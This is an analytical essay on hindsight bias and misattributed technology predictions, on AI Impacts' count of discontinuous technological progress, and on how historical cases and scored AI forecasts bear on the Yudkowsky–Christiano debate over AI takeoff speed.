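These experiments all covered much shorter periods than the memories people use in arguments about technology. Going by the dates Fischhoff and Beyth give, their longest gap between a forecast and its recall was just under eight months. Someone recalling in 2020 what they had expected of the internet in 1990 was looking back thirty years, more than forty times as long.

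Laboratory results give some idea of which way such memories drift. Bernstein and colleagues describe a theory in which a person's original answer and the correct answer both leave traces in memory, and the stronger trace has more influence on what the person recalls. Consistent with this theory, people show more bias after hearing the correct answer three times than after hearing it once. They show less bias if they wait a week after learning the correct answer before trying to recall their own, presumably because they have begun to forget the correct one. People are reminded every day that mobile phones succeeded, but they rarely have reason to think of what they expected in 1985. On this theory, ordinary hindsight bias about a successful technology should last for decades and may grow.

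Most people never made a forecast, but hindsight can still bias them. Fischhoff and Beyth asked 64 students who had made no predictions about Nixon's trip to China what they would have said beforehand. These students showed much the same bias as those who had written their predictions down. Someone who gave no thought to the internet in 1985 could therefore sincerely remember having expected it.

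People's memories may also change when they later learn about related subjects. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, a replication study, describes earlier work by Groß and colleagues in which people's recalled estimates shifted even when they had learned only about other items of the same kind. Thirty years of experience with computers could similarly change what someone remembers expecting of a particular computer.

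It is much harder to say how long reversed hindsight bias lasts. If explanations reduce surprise, most technologies should seem less surprising over time. But people who repeatedly tell a story of surprise may come to remember the story instead of the event. A. Michael Noll's conflicting accounts of AT&T's market research show that even a well-informed person's recollections can be unreliable, though they don't prove that a particular bias was responsible.

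Laboratory results can support a guess about which way people misremember their expectations of a technology that gradually became ordinary, but we can't use them to correct a particular recollection. An adjustment of 10.8 points to the number in Wilbur Wright's 1908 recollection, or in Leo Szilard's account of what Enrico Fermi said, wouldn't recover what Wright or Fermi thought at the time.

### Predictions that nobody made

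Few people have their own memories of older technologies to distort, so most rely on what others repeat. Three of the most popular wrong predictions are hard or impossible to trace to the people said to have made them.

Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, is supposed to have said in 1943 that there was a world market for perhaps five computers. No speech, letter or article from that time contains the remark. The closest known source is a talk that his son, Thomas Watson Jr., gave to IBM's stockholders in 1953. He told them that the company had shown its plans for a new computer, the IBM 701, to about twenty possible customers, expecting five orders, and had received eighteen. Somebody seems to have turned this account of demand for one expensive model into a forecast by his father about all computers.

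The invented quotation is only partly misleading, because it expresses the prevailing view before 1950. Rejecting it and concluding that the computer's success surprised nobody would be a worse mistake than repeating the quotation.

The story about Charles Duell, who ran the US Patent Office in 1899, has less truth in it. He supposedly said that everything that could be invented had been invented, and in some versions he wanted to close the office. His annual report for that year describes a growing number of patents and quotes President William McKinley on how much the country's progress depended on invention. The line appeared in 1899 as a joke in *Punch*.

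An earlier patent commissioner, Henry Ellsworth, wrote in 1843 that the pace of invention seemed to "presage the arrival of that period when human improvement must end". He was marvelling at how fast inventions were coming, and the same report asked for help in dealing with more of them. Later writers may have combined his remark with the joke and attributed both to Duell, though nobody has documented each step.

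Programs on the first IBM personal computers, which ran Microsoft's operating system, could normally use at most 640 kilobytes of memory. In a 1989 talk at the University of Waterloo, Bill Gates recalled thinking that this limit would last about ten years, and said that people had begun to find it a serious problem after about six. He is also supposed to have said in 1981 that 640 kilobytes "ought to be enough for anybody", but he has denied it, and nobody has found a source from that year.

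If that recollection is right, Gates was wrong by about four years, a much smaller error than the famous version implies. But he described his expectation eight years later, when he already knew the answer, so his account has the same weakness as Wright's story about 1901. Hindsight bias would have pulled the figure he remembered toward the actual six years, so his real expectation may have been longer than ten.

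Real quotations can also come to sound more foolish as people repeat them, which may have happened to Ernest Rutherford's "moonshine" remark. Other predictions, such as Robert Metcalfe's that the internet would collapse, are real and were embarrassing as originally made. Readers can't tell false quotations from real ones without looking for a dated source, and failing to find a source doesn't prove that none exists.

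False predictions are more quotable than true ones because they are short, have a famous speaker, and make the person quoting them feel wise. An accurate account of what IBM expected to sell in the early 1950s, for example, would take a paragraph and wouldn't be funny. False predictions are also useful to anyone who wants to persuade investors to ignore doubters.

Hindsight bias probably helps too, although none of these experiments tested it. Once people know that computers succeeded, they overestimate how clearly others could have seen it coming, as Fischhoff's students did when they guessed other students' answers. A head of IBM who expected to sell five computers then looks like a fool instead of someone with little to go on. So the "I knew it all along" bias may not conflict with the popular stories of experts who knew nothing, because it makes those stories funny.

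Hindsight also makes correct forecasts dull. Vinton Cerf's accurate forecast of the internet's growth now sounds obvious, and hardly anyone quotes it. A collection of predictions that people still repeat will therefore contain too many failures, even if every quotation is genuine.

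## How does remembered surprise bias the historical cases used to argue about jumps in AI?

People who argue about AI from history tend to remember technologies that arrived suddenly, so they probably overestimate how often sudden jumps happen. Hindsight has the opposite effect because it makes past jumps look expected. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, but simple arithmetic shows that either could change the apparent rate of jumps by about a factor of two.

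If past technologies often made decades of progress at once, AI might do the same. People would then have little time to prepare, and whoever was ahead might gain a great deal of power. If such jumps were rare, AI will more likely improve in steps that people can watch. Both arguments depend on a count of past jumps, and the count depends on which technologies someone thought to include.

### How AI Impacts looked for jumps

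AI Impacts, a research group, has made probably the most careful count of sudden jumps in past technology. It started with about ninety suggestions from questions on Facebook and Quora, personal contacts and a reward offered on its website, according to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. The researchers also searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt bends. Hsu (2015), in *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*, reported that the rewards ran from $50 to $500 an example. The group also asked for cases that "seem intuitively discontinuous", even if they didn't fit its definition. Much of the list therefore began as people's impressions of what had been sudden.

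The researchers then checked these impressions against data. For each suggestion, they looked for measures of progress with a historical record. The cotton gin, which removes seeds from cotton, might have changed how much cotton a worker could clean in a day, the cost of cleaning it, or the number of injuries. They skipped measures that nobody cares about. They left out many suggestions because they could not find data, and about fifty remained unexamined or unfinished.

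They measured each jump in years of earlier progress:

size of jump = (new value − last value) / earlier yearly rate − years since the last value

Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and an invention now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate. Five of those years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. If the measure had been growing by a steady percentage, the calculation uses logarithms. Something that grows by 2 percent a year takes about 35 years to double, so an invention that doubles it immediately makes a jump of about 35 years.

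A sudden gain that only returns a measure to its earlier trend doesn't count as a jump. If a measure stays flat for a century and then rises at once to the level the old trend predicted, the size of the jump is zero.

AI Impacts recorded every jump of ten years or more and classed those of at least a hundred years as large. A researcher then judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough to make the new value an obvious break. If the earlier trend rests on a few scattered records from the Middle Ages, almost any new value will miss a line drawn through them.

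### What the count found

AI Impacts examined 38 trends. Twenty of them had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had a jump of a century or more. Altogether 63 events produced 88 jumps, but only ten events produced a clear jump of over a century:

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
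| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | About 2,100 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | About 1,300 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | About 230 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | About 350 |
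| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A copper oxide superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Some of these jumps had little practical value. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and lost money for years. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris from 75 miles away, was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. The first transatlantic telegraph cable worked for about a month and took 16 hours to send 98 words. At that speed, a ship would have delivered a long letter sooner.

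The size of a jump can also depend on the curve that researchers expect a trend to follow. Grace usually assumed that progress was linear or exponential, but British warships had been growing in size along a curve that would have reached infinity around the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of the trend, and the warships showed no jumps.

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had a clear jump of more than a century's worth of progress. AI Impacts warns that it chose trends it thought likely to contain jumps, so this share is at best "a loose upper bound" for similar trends, not the chance that a new technology will make such a jump. The true share for similar trends could still be higher, because the researchers studied some trends for only short periods and could have missed jumps outside them.

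Grace ended up thinking that jumps were more common than she had believed. Good examples had been hard to find, since famous suggestions often turned out to show smooth progress, and she had taken this as a sign that there weren't many. Later she received better suggestions, and the team found jumps where it hadn't been looking for them. People had suggested many false examples from memory and overlooked some real ones.

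### Sempere's estimate from Wikipedia

Nuño Sempere, a forecasting researcher, tried to estimate how often technologies jump without starting from a list of suspected jumps. His *a prior for technological discontinuities* covers 50 technologies taken from Wikipedia's coverage of the history of technology, including aviation and radar but also hearing aids, roller coasters and portable gas stoves. After some quick reading on each, he judged that 19 had made a jump, 13 might have, and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24 percent of the list.

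Sempere then assumed that a closer study would confirm about a third of the big jumps as clear and century-sized. That leaves 4 technologies in 50, or roughly 10 percent. Counting from 1750, or from a technology's beginnings if those came later, the first big jump took 88 years on average. He therefore gave a technology that jumps at all about a 1 percent chance of doing so in any one year. If that chance stays constant, the chance of a clear, century-sized jump within 20 years is small:

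0.10 × (1 − 0.99²⁰) ≈ 0.018

For AI, he raised the figures to a 30 percent chance of ever making such a jump and a 2 percent chance each year if it does, which comes to about 10 percent over 20 years. He said he based this adjustment on his forecasting experience and had no principled method for it.

Sempere suspected that his interest in jumps made him see too many of them, and suggested pooling several people's judgements. A researcher from AI Impacts partly checked his list in the comments. AI Impacts had investigated seven of the technologies that Sempere listed as plausible big jumps, and had confirmed three. If the same share of his 12 big jumps held up, about 5 of the 50 technologies would have made a clear jump of a century's progress, which is consistent with his guess of 10 percent, though seven cases is a very small sample.

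The same researcher pointed out that some entries in Sempere's list were much broader than others. Robotics contains hundreds of separate technologies, so a jump somewhere in its history is weak evidence about a typical robot part. Sempere then checked and found big jumps in 24 percent of the broad entries and 24 percent of the narrow ones.

His list doesn't entirely avoid the problem of memory. Failed inventions seldom get a history on Wikipedia. He relied on articles written by people who knew how each technology turned out, and they may have made some inventions seem more sudden than they were and others more gradual. His rate also covers a jump at any point in a technology's history, while most arguments about AI concern a jump around the time it matches human ability.

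Another commenter thought the distinction nearly useless for AI, because anyone who searches enough archives can find some measure that rose smoothly. He proposed asking how suddenly a change affected particular groups. European ships might have improved gradually for centuries, but the Aztecs encountered them suddenly. His question is reasonable, but it is about surprise, which a count of jumps can't measure.

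### Jumps without surprise, and surprise without jumps

People could have predicted the jump in delivery speed that came with the first intercontinental missile. When the Soviet Union tested it in August 1957, the shortest time for delivering a weapon from Moscow to New York fell from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it can cross an ocean only if it is going fast enough when its engines stop. Grace calculates that the shortest Atlantic crossing needed roughly 7,000 knots, while the record for carrying a weapon across was under 300. Rockets were also improving faster than aircraft, so anyone following both trends could have worked out that the record would leap as soon as a rocket could make the trip.

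Someone with the right two graphs could have foreseen the jump, but experts didn't necessarily predict it. Vannevar Bush, for example, dismissed the idea of such a missile in 1945.

The first non-stop transatlantic flight made a jump for much the same reason. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one of them could fly about 1,600 miles, when all the progress since the Wright brothers showed up in the record at once.

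With superconductors, the surprise came before the jump. The copper oxide that Bednorz and Müller reported in 1986 startled physicists because of what it was made of. But it was only 26 years ahead of an uneven trend, and Grace did not count that as a clear break. The 140-year jump came the next year from a related material, when physicists already knew what kind of material to look for. The cost of solar power surprised specialists without any jump, because its decline did not slow as they had expected.

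Penicillin is famous as a medical breakthrough, so AI Impacts expected to find a jump in the treatment of syphilis, one of the drug's main uses. It found no jump of ten years or more in American cases or deaths, and deaths fell fastest slightly before penicillin could have been in wide use. Doctors already had a drug nicknamed the "magic bullet", and penicillin doesn't seem to have been much more effective than that drug was in patients who took it. Penicillin's main advantage was being far less unpleasant to take. Someone who remembers penicillin as a sudden leap would be wrong about every measure of syphilis that AI Impacts checked, though it looked only briefly at how well the treatments worked, and penicillin may have made a jump against other infections.

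Korzekwa, who worked on the investigation, often found that lesser-known earlier progress made a famous leap smaller or eliminated it. The laser is the best example. Explosive argon flashes, which hardly anyone remembers, were developed during the Manhattan Project and had already produced a large jump in the brightness of artificial light by 1943, so the laser of 1960 had a much higher record to beat. Similarly, two other industrial methods of making nitrogen compounds for fertiliser came before the Haber process, which gets most of the credit.

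He also noticed that the first version of an invention is usually almost useless. The first laser made a spot too dim to photograph for publication, and the first aircraft to fly the Atlantic non-stop crash-landed in Ireland. He found that progress then often speeds up. Before 1945 the brightest artificial light doubled in intensity about every ten years, while after the laser it doubled every six months for more than 15 years. A story that leaves out the dim first laser and the bright lamps before it will make several quick steps sound like a single jump.

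Nuclear weapons were a major exception, since the first ones destroyed cities. Korzekwa attributes this to wartime secrecy and scarce materials, which pushed the scientists to design a usable weapon before testing the principle. If AI follows the usual pattern, its important new abilities will first appear in poor systems that improve rapidly. He adds that a multi-billion-dollar government project might produce another exception.

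### How much memory could distort a list

Suppose that 20 of 100 technologies surprised the people of their time. Writers later cite 60 percent of the surprising ones as examples, and 15 percent of the rest:

surprising technologies remembered: 20 × 0.60 = 12

other technologies remembered: 80 × 0.15 = 12

Half of the 24 remembered technologies are surprising, compared with one in five of all 100. Checking the stories on the list would not reveal this error, because every one of them could be accurate. Someone would have to look for the 76 technologies that are missing.

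Surprising technologies are four times as likely to be remembered here, so the odds that a technology was surprising rise from 20:80 among all technologies to 80:80 among remembered ones. A reader who knew this ratio could recover the true odds by dividing the remembered odds by it. A list that was half surprises would imply a true share of 33 percent if surprising technologies were only twice as likely to be remembered, and 9 percent if they were ten times as likely.

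The same correction shows how much AI Impacts' result depends on how it chose trends. Twelve of its trends had a clear jump of over a century and 26 did not. If trends with such a jump were four times as likely to enter the study, the true odds would be 3:26, a share of about 10 percent. If they were ten times as likely, the share would be about 4 percent. These multipliers are guesses, and nobody has a sample of ordinary trends from which to estimate a better one.

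Memory can also attach the wrong label to a technology. Let *p* be the true share of surprising technologies, *s* the chance that people remember a real surprise as one, and *f* the chance that they remember an unsurprising technology as a surprise:

recalled share = p·s + (1 − p)·f

If 20 percent of technologies were surprising at the time (*p* = 0.2), and people remember 70 percent of those (*s* = 0.7) and 25 percent of the rest (*f* = 0.25) as surprising, the recalled share is 0.14 + 0.20 = 0.34. People have forgotten nearly a third of the real surprises but still remember too many overall, because there are four times as many unsurprising technologies. Almost 60 percent of the technologies they remember as surprising (0.20 of 0.34) were not surprising at the time.

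When surprises are rare, a few falsely remembered ones are enough to inflate the total. With *p* and *s* unchanged, the recalled share is too high whenever *f* is above 0.075. Memory can also understate the share. If hindsight makes most past events feel expected, *s* might be 0.4 and *f* only 0.05, which would give a recalled share of 0.12, well below the true 0.2.

Correcting a recalled share requires knowing *s* and *f* quite precisely:

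p = (recalled share − f) / (s − f)

If people recall 34 percent of technologies as surprising, the true share depends on *s*, the fraction of surprising technologies they recall as surprising, and *f*, the fraction of unsurprising ones they misremember as surprising. With *s* at 0.7, the true share is about 35 percent when *f* is 0.15, 20 percent when *f* is 0.25, and 10 percent when *f* is 0.30. The hindsight experiments covered only weeks or months and don't provide values for *s* or *f*.

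The two distortions don't simply add up. Suppose writers first choose a list that is half surprises, then mislabel cases at the same rates as before. They correctly remember 35 percent of the list as surprises and wrongly remember another 12.5 percent that way, for a total of 47.5 percent. Mislabelling raised the share from 20 percent to 34 before, but here it lowers the share slightly, from 50 percent, because the list contains more real surprises to forget.

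The main worry with AI Impacts' cases is how they were selected, since it calculated the jumps from records and did not ask people how surprised they had been. But gaps in the records can also create apparent jumps. Two obscure cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, each look like over a thousand years of progress at once, and AI Impacts thinks this could easily be because it doesn't know about earlier machines.

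### How Yudkowsky and Christiano use history

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two AI safety researchers, have argued for years about takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI will go from modest effects on the world to overwhelming ones. Christiano expects a comparatively gradual takeoff. He predicted, in the essay that Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated, that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Yudkowsky thinks growth could stay close to normal until an AI powerful enough to kill everyone appears.

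Christiano argues from what he sees as regularities in the history of technology. Valuable inventions usually need a lot of work, and the more valuable something would be, the more people work on it. They find the easy improvements early, so a newcomer rarely leaps far ahead. In his view, few people competed with the Wright brothers because their aircraft was worth little until others had greatly improved it. AI is already a large industry and will be far larger before it becomes dangerous, so he expects it to develop more like semiconductors than like early aircraft.

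Yudkowsky replies with the cases of the Wright brothers' aircraft, the first nuclear reactor, and AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016. He thinks important technologies often start as odd prototypes outside the main work of a busy field. Many people were spending money on transport in 1903, but hardly any of that money went into flying machines. Christiano answers that AlphaGo shows what happens when a large laboratory enters a field previously left to individual programmers, and that the resulting jump amounted to only a few years of progress.

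The reactor is Yudkowsky's clearest example of a small change with a huge effect. The multiplication factor of a chain reaction is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. Over 10,000 generations, a factor of 0.999 reduces the number of neutrons to about 1/22,000 of what it was, while a factor of 1.001 multiplies it by about 22,000. Yudkowsky says an almost-working reactor preceded the working one, but only by about an hour.

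He therefore thinks that people can always find a predecessor afterwards and call the progress gradual. Scott Alexander illustrates the point in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* by imagining an AI whose IQ triples every year. It gets a paper in a minor journal the year it goes from 5 to 15, and transforms society the year it goes from 66 to 200. Someone who later finds the right measure will see the same steady growth in both years. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* notes that the Industrial Revolution lies on a single accelerating curve of world output, yet looks like an explosion on a scale of thousands of years.

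Selective memory would do more damage to Yudkowsky's argument. His cases are among the most retold in the history of technology, and people rarely tell stories about gradual improvements, such as those to ball bearings. Near the end of the discussion, he wrote that the history he knew was usually about someone leaving the popular path, but that perhaps this was "a selective focus of history on the more interesting cases". The objection affects any claim that jumps happen often, but not his claim that they can happen, since one real example is enough to prove that.

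Korzekwa's findings also count against some of Yudkowsky's reasoning. Yudkowsky asks which cryptocurrency had most of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions a year earlier. There may not have been one, but people had forgotten the argon flash, so failing to remember a predecessor is weak evidence that none existed. The argon flash is also a better predecessor than the nearly working reactor, because it had already raised the record for brightness, while the reactor had produced hardly any power an hour before it worked.

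Ordinary hindsight bias is a greater danger to Christiano's argument. If people forget that a breakthrough surprised them, history will seem more gradual and predictable than it was. He could also find too much continuity by picking the measure or the curve after seeing the result, as the *Great Eastern* shows. The semiconductor industry may be a biased example, because it has decades of good records partly as a result of its steady improvement, while a technology that appears suddenly has no earlier record for comparison.

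Yudkowsky had said that recent AI systems caught people with views like Christiano's off guard. Christiano objected that nobody could claim this without having said beforehand what they expected, and he asked for predictions so that surprise could be judged from a record instead of from memory. They tried to agree on a bet about the income from Codex, a programming assistant made by OpenAI. Christiano expected the income to grow smoothly, but Yudkowsky would commit only to "literally anything else but that", so they ended the conversation without a bet.

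They had trouble partly because Yudkowsky's theory makes few distinctive predictions about the years before the final jump. *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* describes the disagreement as being about whether most of the improvement will come from existing systems moving along their current curves or from new systems that start on steeper ones. Grace replied that by a discontinuity she usually means one system doing much better than the one before it. A new system on a steeper curve might start out no better than the old ones, and her method would then record no jump when it appeared.

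### Does AI belong to any useful reference class?

All these arguments need a reference class, and AI Impacts' own results show how much depends on choosing it:

| Kind of measure | Example | Trends | With a jump of 10 years or more | With a jump of 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A feature of a product | Size of the largest ship | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| A technical feature | Brightest artificial light | 8 | 4 | 3 |
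| How well a product does its main job | Cotton cleaned per worker per day | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Everything else | Price of books, deaths from syphilis | 8 | 1 | 1 |

Someone who compares AI to the features of products will expect a jump, because 13 of those 16 trends had one. Jumps were less common in how well products do their main job, with 2 in 6 trends and none of a century or more. AI Impacts included two trends from AI itself, the strength of chess programs and the accuracy of image recognition. Neither had a jump of ten years, but two cases are too few to treat as a separate class.

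The low figures for overall performance fit Christiano's view that people use up the easy gains on the measures they care about most. But they support it only weakly, because performance is harder to measure than size and there could be jumps in the missing data.

In a later discussion among Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, two other AI researchers, Rohin Shah and Rob Bensinger, disagreed about whether to use such rates at all. Bensinger had described someone in 1800 who hears that a new kind of bomb will be able to destroy a city, and who must guess whether it will also destroy the Earth. Shah replied that if 1 technology in 20 had had a vastly larger effect than those before it, he would start at 5 percent, and would raise that figure on learning that the bomb used entirely new physics. He also started from about 5 percent for AI, and knew of nothing comparable to new physics that would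 make him change it much.

Bensinger thought this rate was almost irrelevant. He argued that physics does not depend on how important people find an invention, so the modest effects of early steam engines and telescopes are no evidence about the first machine that can reason like a scientist. He compared Shah's approach to entering a bookshop and worrying that most shops don't sell books. Once you know what kind of shop it is, he wrote, the general rate "just goes out the window". He thought the relevant precedent was the human species, which has already taken over the world through its general intelligence.

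Yudkowsky relies on the same precedent. He says chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the human brain's design but far less than 10 percent of the human effect on the world. Christiano replies that evolution was not trying to make chimpanzees useful, whereas companies will try to make every version of AI as useful as they can. Popular history can't have distorted this case the way it distorts stories about inventors, but this is only one case, and evolution is a very different process from engineering.

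Earlier in the discussion, Shah had given a reasonable argument for using general rates. If new discoveries rarely have large immediate effects in any field, there may be a common cause that nobody has identified, and it could apply to AI too. Bensinger accepted the logic but doubted it could justify near-certainty. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about AI. Shah saw no sign that human-level AI would differ in kind from existing systems, while Bensinger expected it to be able to do things existing systems could not, such as original science.

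The accuracy of the historical rate matters even to someone who sides with Bensinger, unless the specific evidence about AI is very strong. Suppose one person starts with a 10 percent chance of a jump and another, relying on a list of memorable cases, starts with 30 percent. Both then see evidence that is ten times as likely if AI is going to jump as if it isn't. Multiplying their odds by ten takes the first person to 53 percent and the second to 81. If the evidence were a hundred times as likely, they would reach 92 and 98 percent, and their different starting points would hardly matter.

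## Has AI progress been surprising on the written record?

Most people who have made numerical forecasts of AI progress since about 2021 have underestimated it, especially in mathematics. Forecasters overestimated progress on self-driving cars, and company leaders have usually named dates that were too early. Many of these forecasts include probabilities as well as dates, so anyone can calculate how surprised the forecasters should have been.

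### A century of stories and a date of 2054

Kevin Kelly, who thinks society failed to anticipate the internet, believes it made the opposite error with AI. In The Technium he calls AI "Over-Expected", because people had spent a century imagining intelligent machines and nearly always expected them to do something terrible to society. He thinks this has left the public wary, and that even the impressive answers of language models feel like an improvement to Google search that people already expected.

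He is right about the stories, but films about robots taking over are not dated forecasts. Specialists who gave dates expected some abilities to arrive much later than they did. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, describes a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences. Their median estimate was that AI would not solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

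Something similar had happened with language. A reader of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey* complained that researchers surveyed in 2022 had put several milestones about five years away, including some that ChatGPT reached a few months later and at least one that AI had already reached. The reader suspected that experts had done better in the 2016 survey only by luck.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

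Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano recorded different forecasts for AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad, in which the world's best school students try to solve six problems over two days. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8 percent chance that an AI would win gold in one of the contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16 percent, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

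Several other people had given probabilities too:

| Forecaster | Chance of gold by 2025 | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 2.3% | 5.4 bits |
| Christiano | 8% | 3.6 bits |
| Specialists, 2022 tournament | 8.6% | 3.5 bits |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 2.6 bits |
| A reader of Christiano's post | 30% | 1.7 bits |
| Manifold, an online prediction market | 40% | 1.3 bits |

The market's probability of a gold medal was about 17 times the superforecasters'. It had been 58 percent until one trader bet it down to 40, calling the price a steal but complaining that the stake would be locked up for years. Traders used play money and had little reason to correct a bad price, so the 40 percent is weak evidence of what informed people believed. Still, another reader of Christiano's post thought most people working in deep learning would put the probability above 16 percent, and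 someone else announced a real-money bet in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*. The medal was a big surprise to superforecasters but a fairly small one to some people who followed the field.

Christiano had calculated beforehand that a gold would give Yudkowsky one bit of credit, because Yudkowsky's probability was twice his own, while no gold would give Christiano about an eighth of a bit. If there was a gold, someone who had trusted the two men equally should in principle trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. Christiano thought a much smaller change would be reasonable, since neither of them had considered the question very carefully.

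### The school mathematics benchmark

Forecasters had already underestimated AI on MATH, a benchmark of problems from school mathematics competitions. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt sponsored a contest whose combined forecast was that the best model would solve about 13 percent of the problems by June 2022 and about half by 2025. A Google model solved half of them in June 2022.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament included the benchmarks MATH, MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long passages). Superforecasters assigned probabilities of 9.3, 7.2 and 20.1 percent, respectively, to the scores that models later achieved, while specialists assigned 21.4, 25 and 43.5 percent. With the Olympiad included, the four results add up to about 15 bits of surprise for the superforecasters and 9 for the specialists.

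These totals are better for comparing the two groups than for judging either one alone, because the probability of a score depends on how wide a range of scores a forecaster is asked about. The four results are also closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones, because a single unexpectedly good period for language models could account for all of them.

The forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies. The median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram among superforecasters and $3.50 among specialists, but the actual price was $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did. Over all 38 questions with known answers, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate.

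### Scoring the forecasts of 2025 and 2026

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and many readers accused him of falling for company hype. In October 2026 he scored the previous 18 months of forecasts, including his own. His worst numerical miss was on FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard math problems. In August 2025 he had forecast that the best model would solve 32 percent of them by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. Models reached 94 percent by September 2026.

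He also gave a 7 percent chance that AI would solve a major open mathematical problem by December 2027, so a solution by then would carry 3.8 bits of surprise. Todd had thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who predicted the progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus had called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

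A different group had done much better on FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores a survey of 421 people, most of whom had heard of it through AI Digest's newsletter or social media posts. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they were far more bullish than the public. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the score was 40.7 percent. Months later, Todd forecast a lower score for the end of 2026 than they had for the end of 2025, although he was more optimistic than most of the panel he had joined.

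Forecasts for several other measures from Todd and from the survey are below, along with what happened:

| What they forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming), end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software), end of 2025 | Survey: 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests), end of 2025 | Survey: 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer), end of 2025 | Survey: 60% | 72.6% |
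| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | Survey: $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem, end of 2025 | Survey: 2% | About 0.6% |

Even this bullish group expected only about half the revenue that three leading companies reached. Many respondents had assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew nearly fivefold. Superforecasters made a smaller error about the following year. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

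The survey also covered OpenAI's ratings of the dangers its own models posed. The median respondent gave a 60 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for cybersecurity, 65 percent for models acting on their own, and 30 percent for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Those forecasts add up to 3.1 bits of surprise, slightly worse than the 3 bits from giving each a 50 percent chance, though three self-assigned ratings are a small test.

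People who follow AI closely were still underestimating some of its progress in 2026. *Hurtling through 2026*, a mid-year check of predictions, counts one about AI playing Pokémon as already falsified. In June, Anthropic's model Fable finished one of the games in about 50 hours. However, according to Todd, most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or the size of the economy. Their errors were mainly about what models could do and how much customers would pay for them.

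### Forecasts of too much progress

Self-driving cars are the clearest case of forecasters expecting too much. Brooks (2023) recounts in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* that Ford had expected to bring the technology to market in 2021. Ford and Volkswagen shut down Argo, their joint company, after spending $3.6 billion on it. Driverless taxis did eventually carry paying passengers, and Kelly considers Waymo's taxis the one AI application that people really want more of. Ford was right that the technology was possible but wrong about when it would be ready and who would supply it.

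Leaders of AI companies have been too optimistic about AI in general. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying in 2025 that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Elon Musk said in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single person by the end of 2025.

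AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks Musk's prediction as a miss. By September 2026 the website had settled five well-known predictions, and only the one about the Olympiad gold medal had come true. In the other three misses, Geoffrey Hinton predicted the end of radiology as a human job, Amodei predicted that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

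Todd, by contrast, thinks company leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that someone who expected their six-month predictions to take six to 18 months would have done well. Both assessments can be right, because a prediction that comes true a year late counts as a miss on the Ledger, while Todd would call it a modest error. The Ledger also deliberately collects the loudest predictions, which are probably the boldest.

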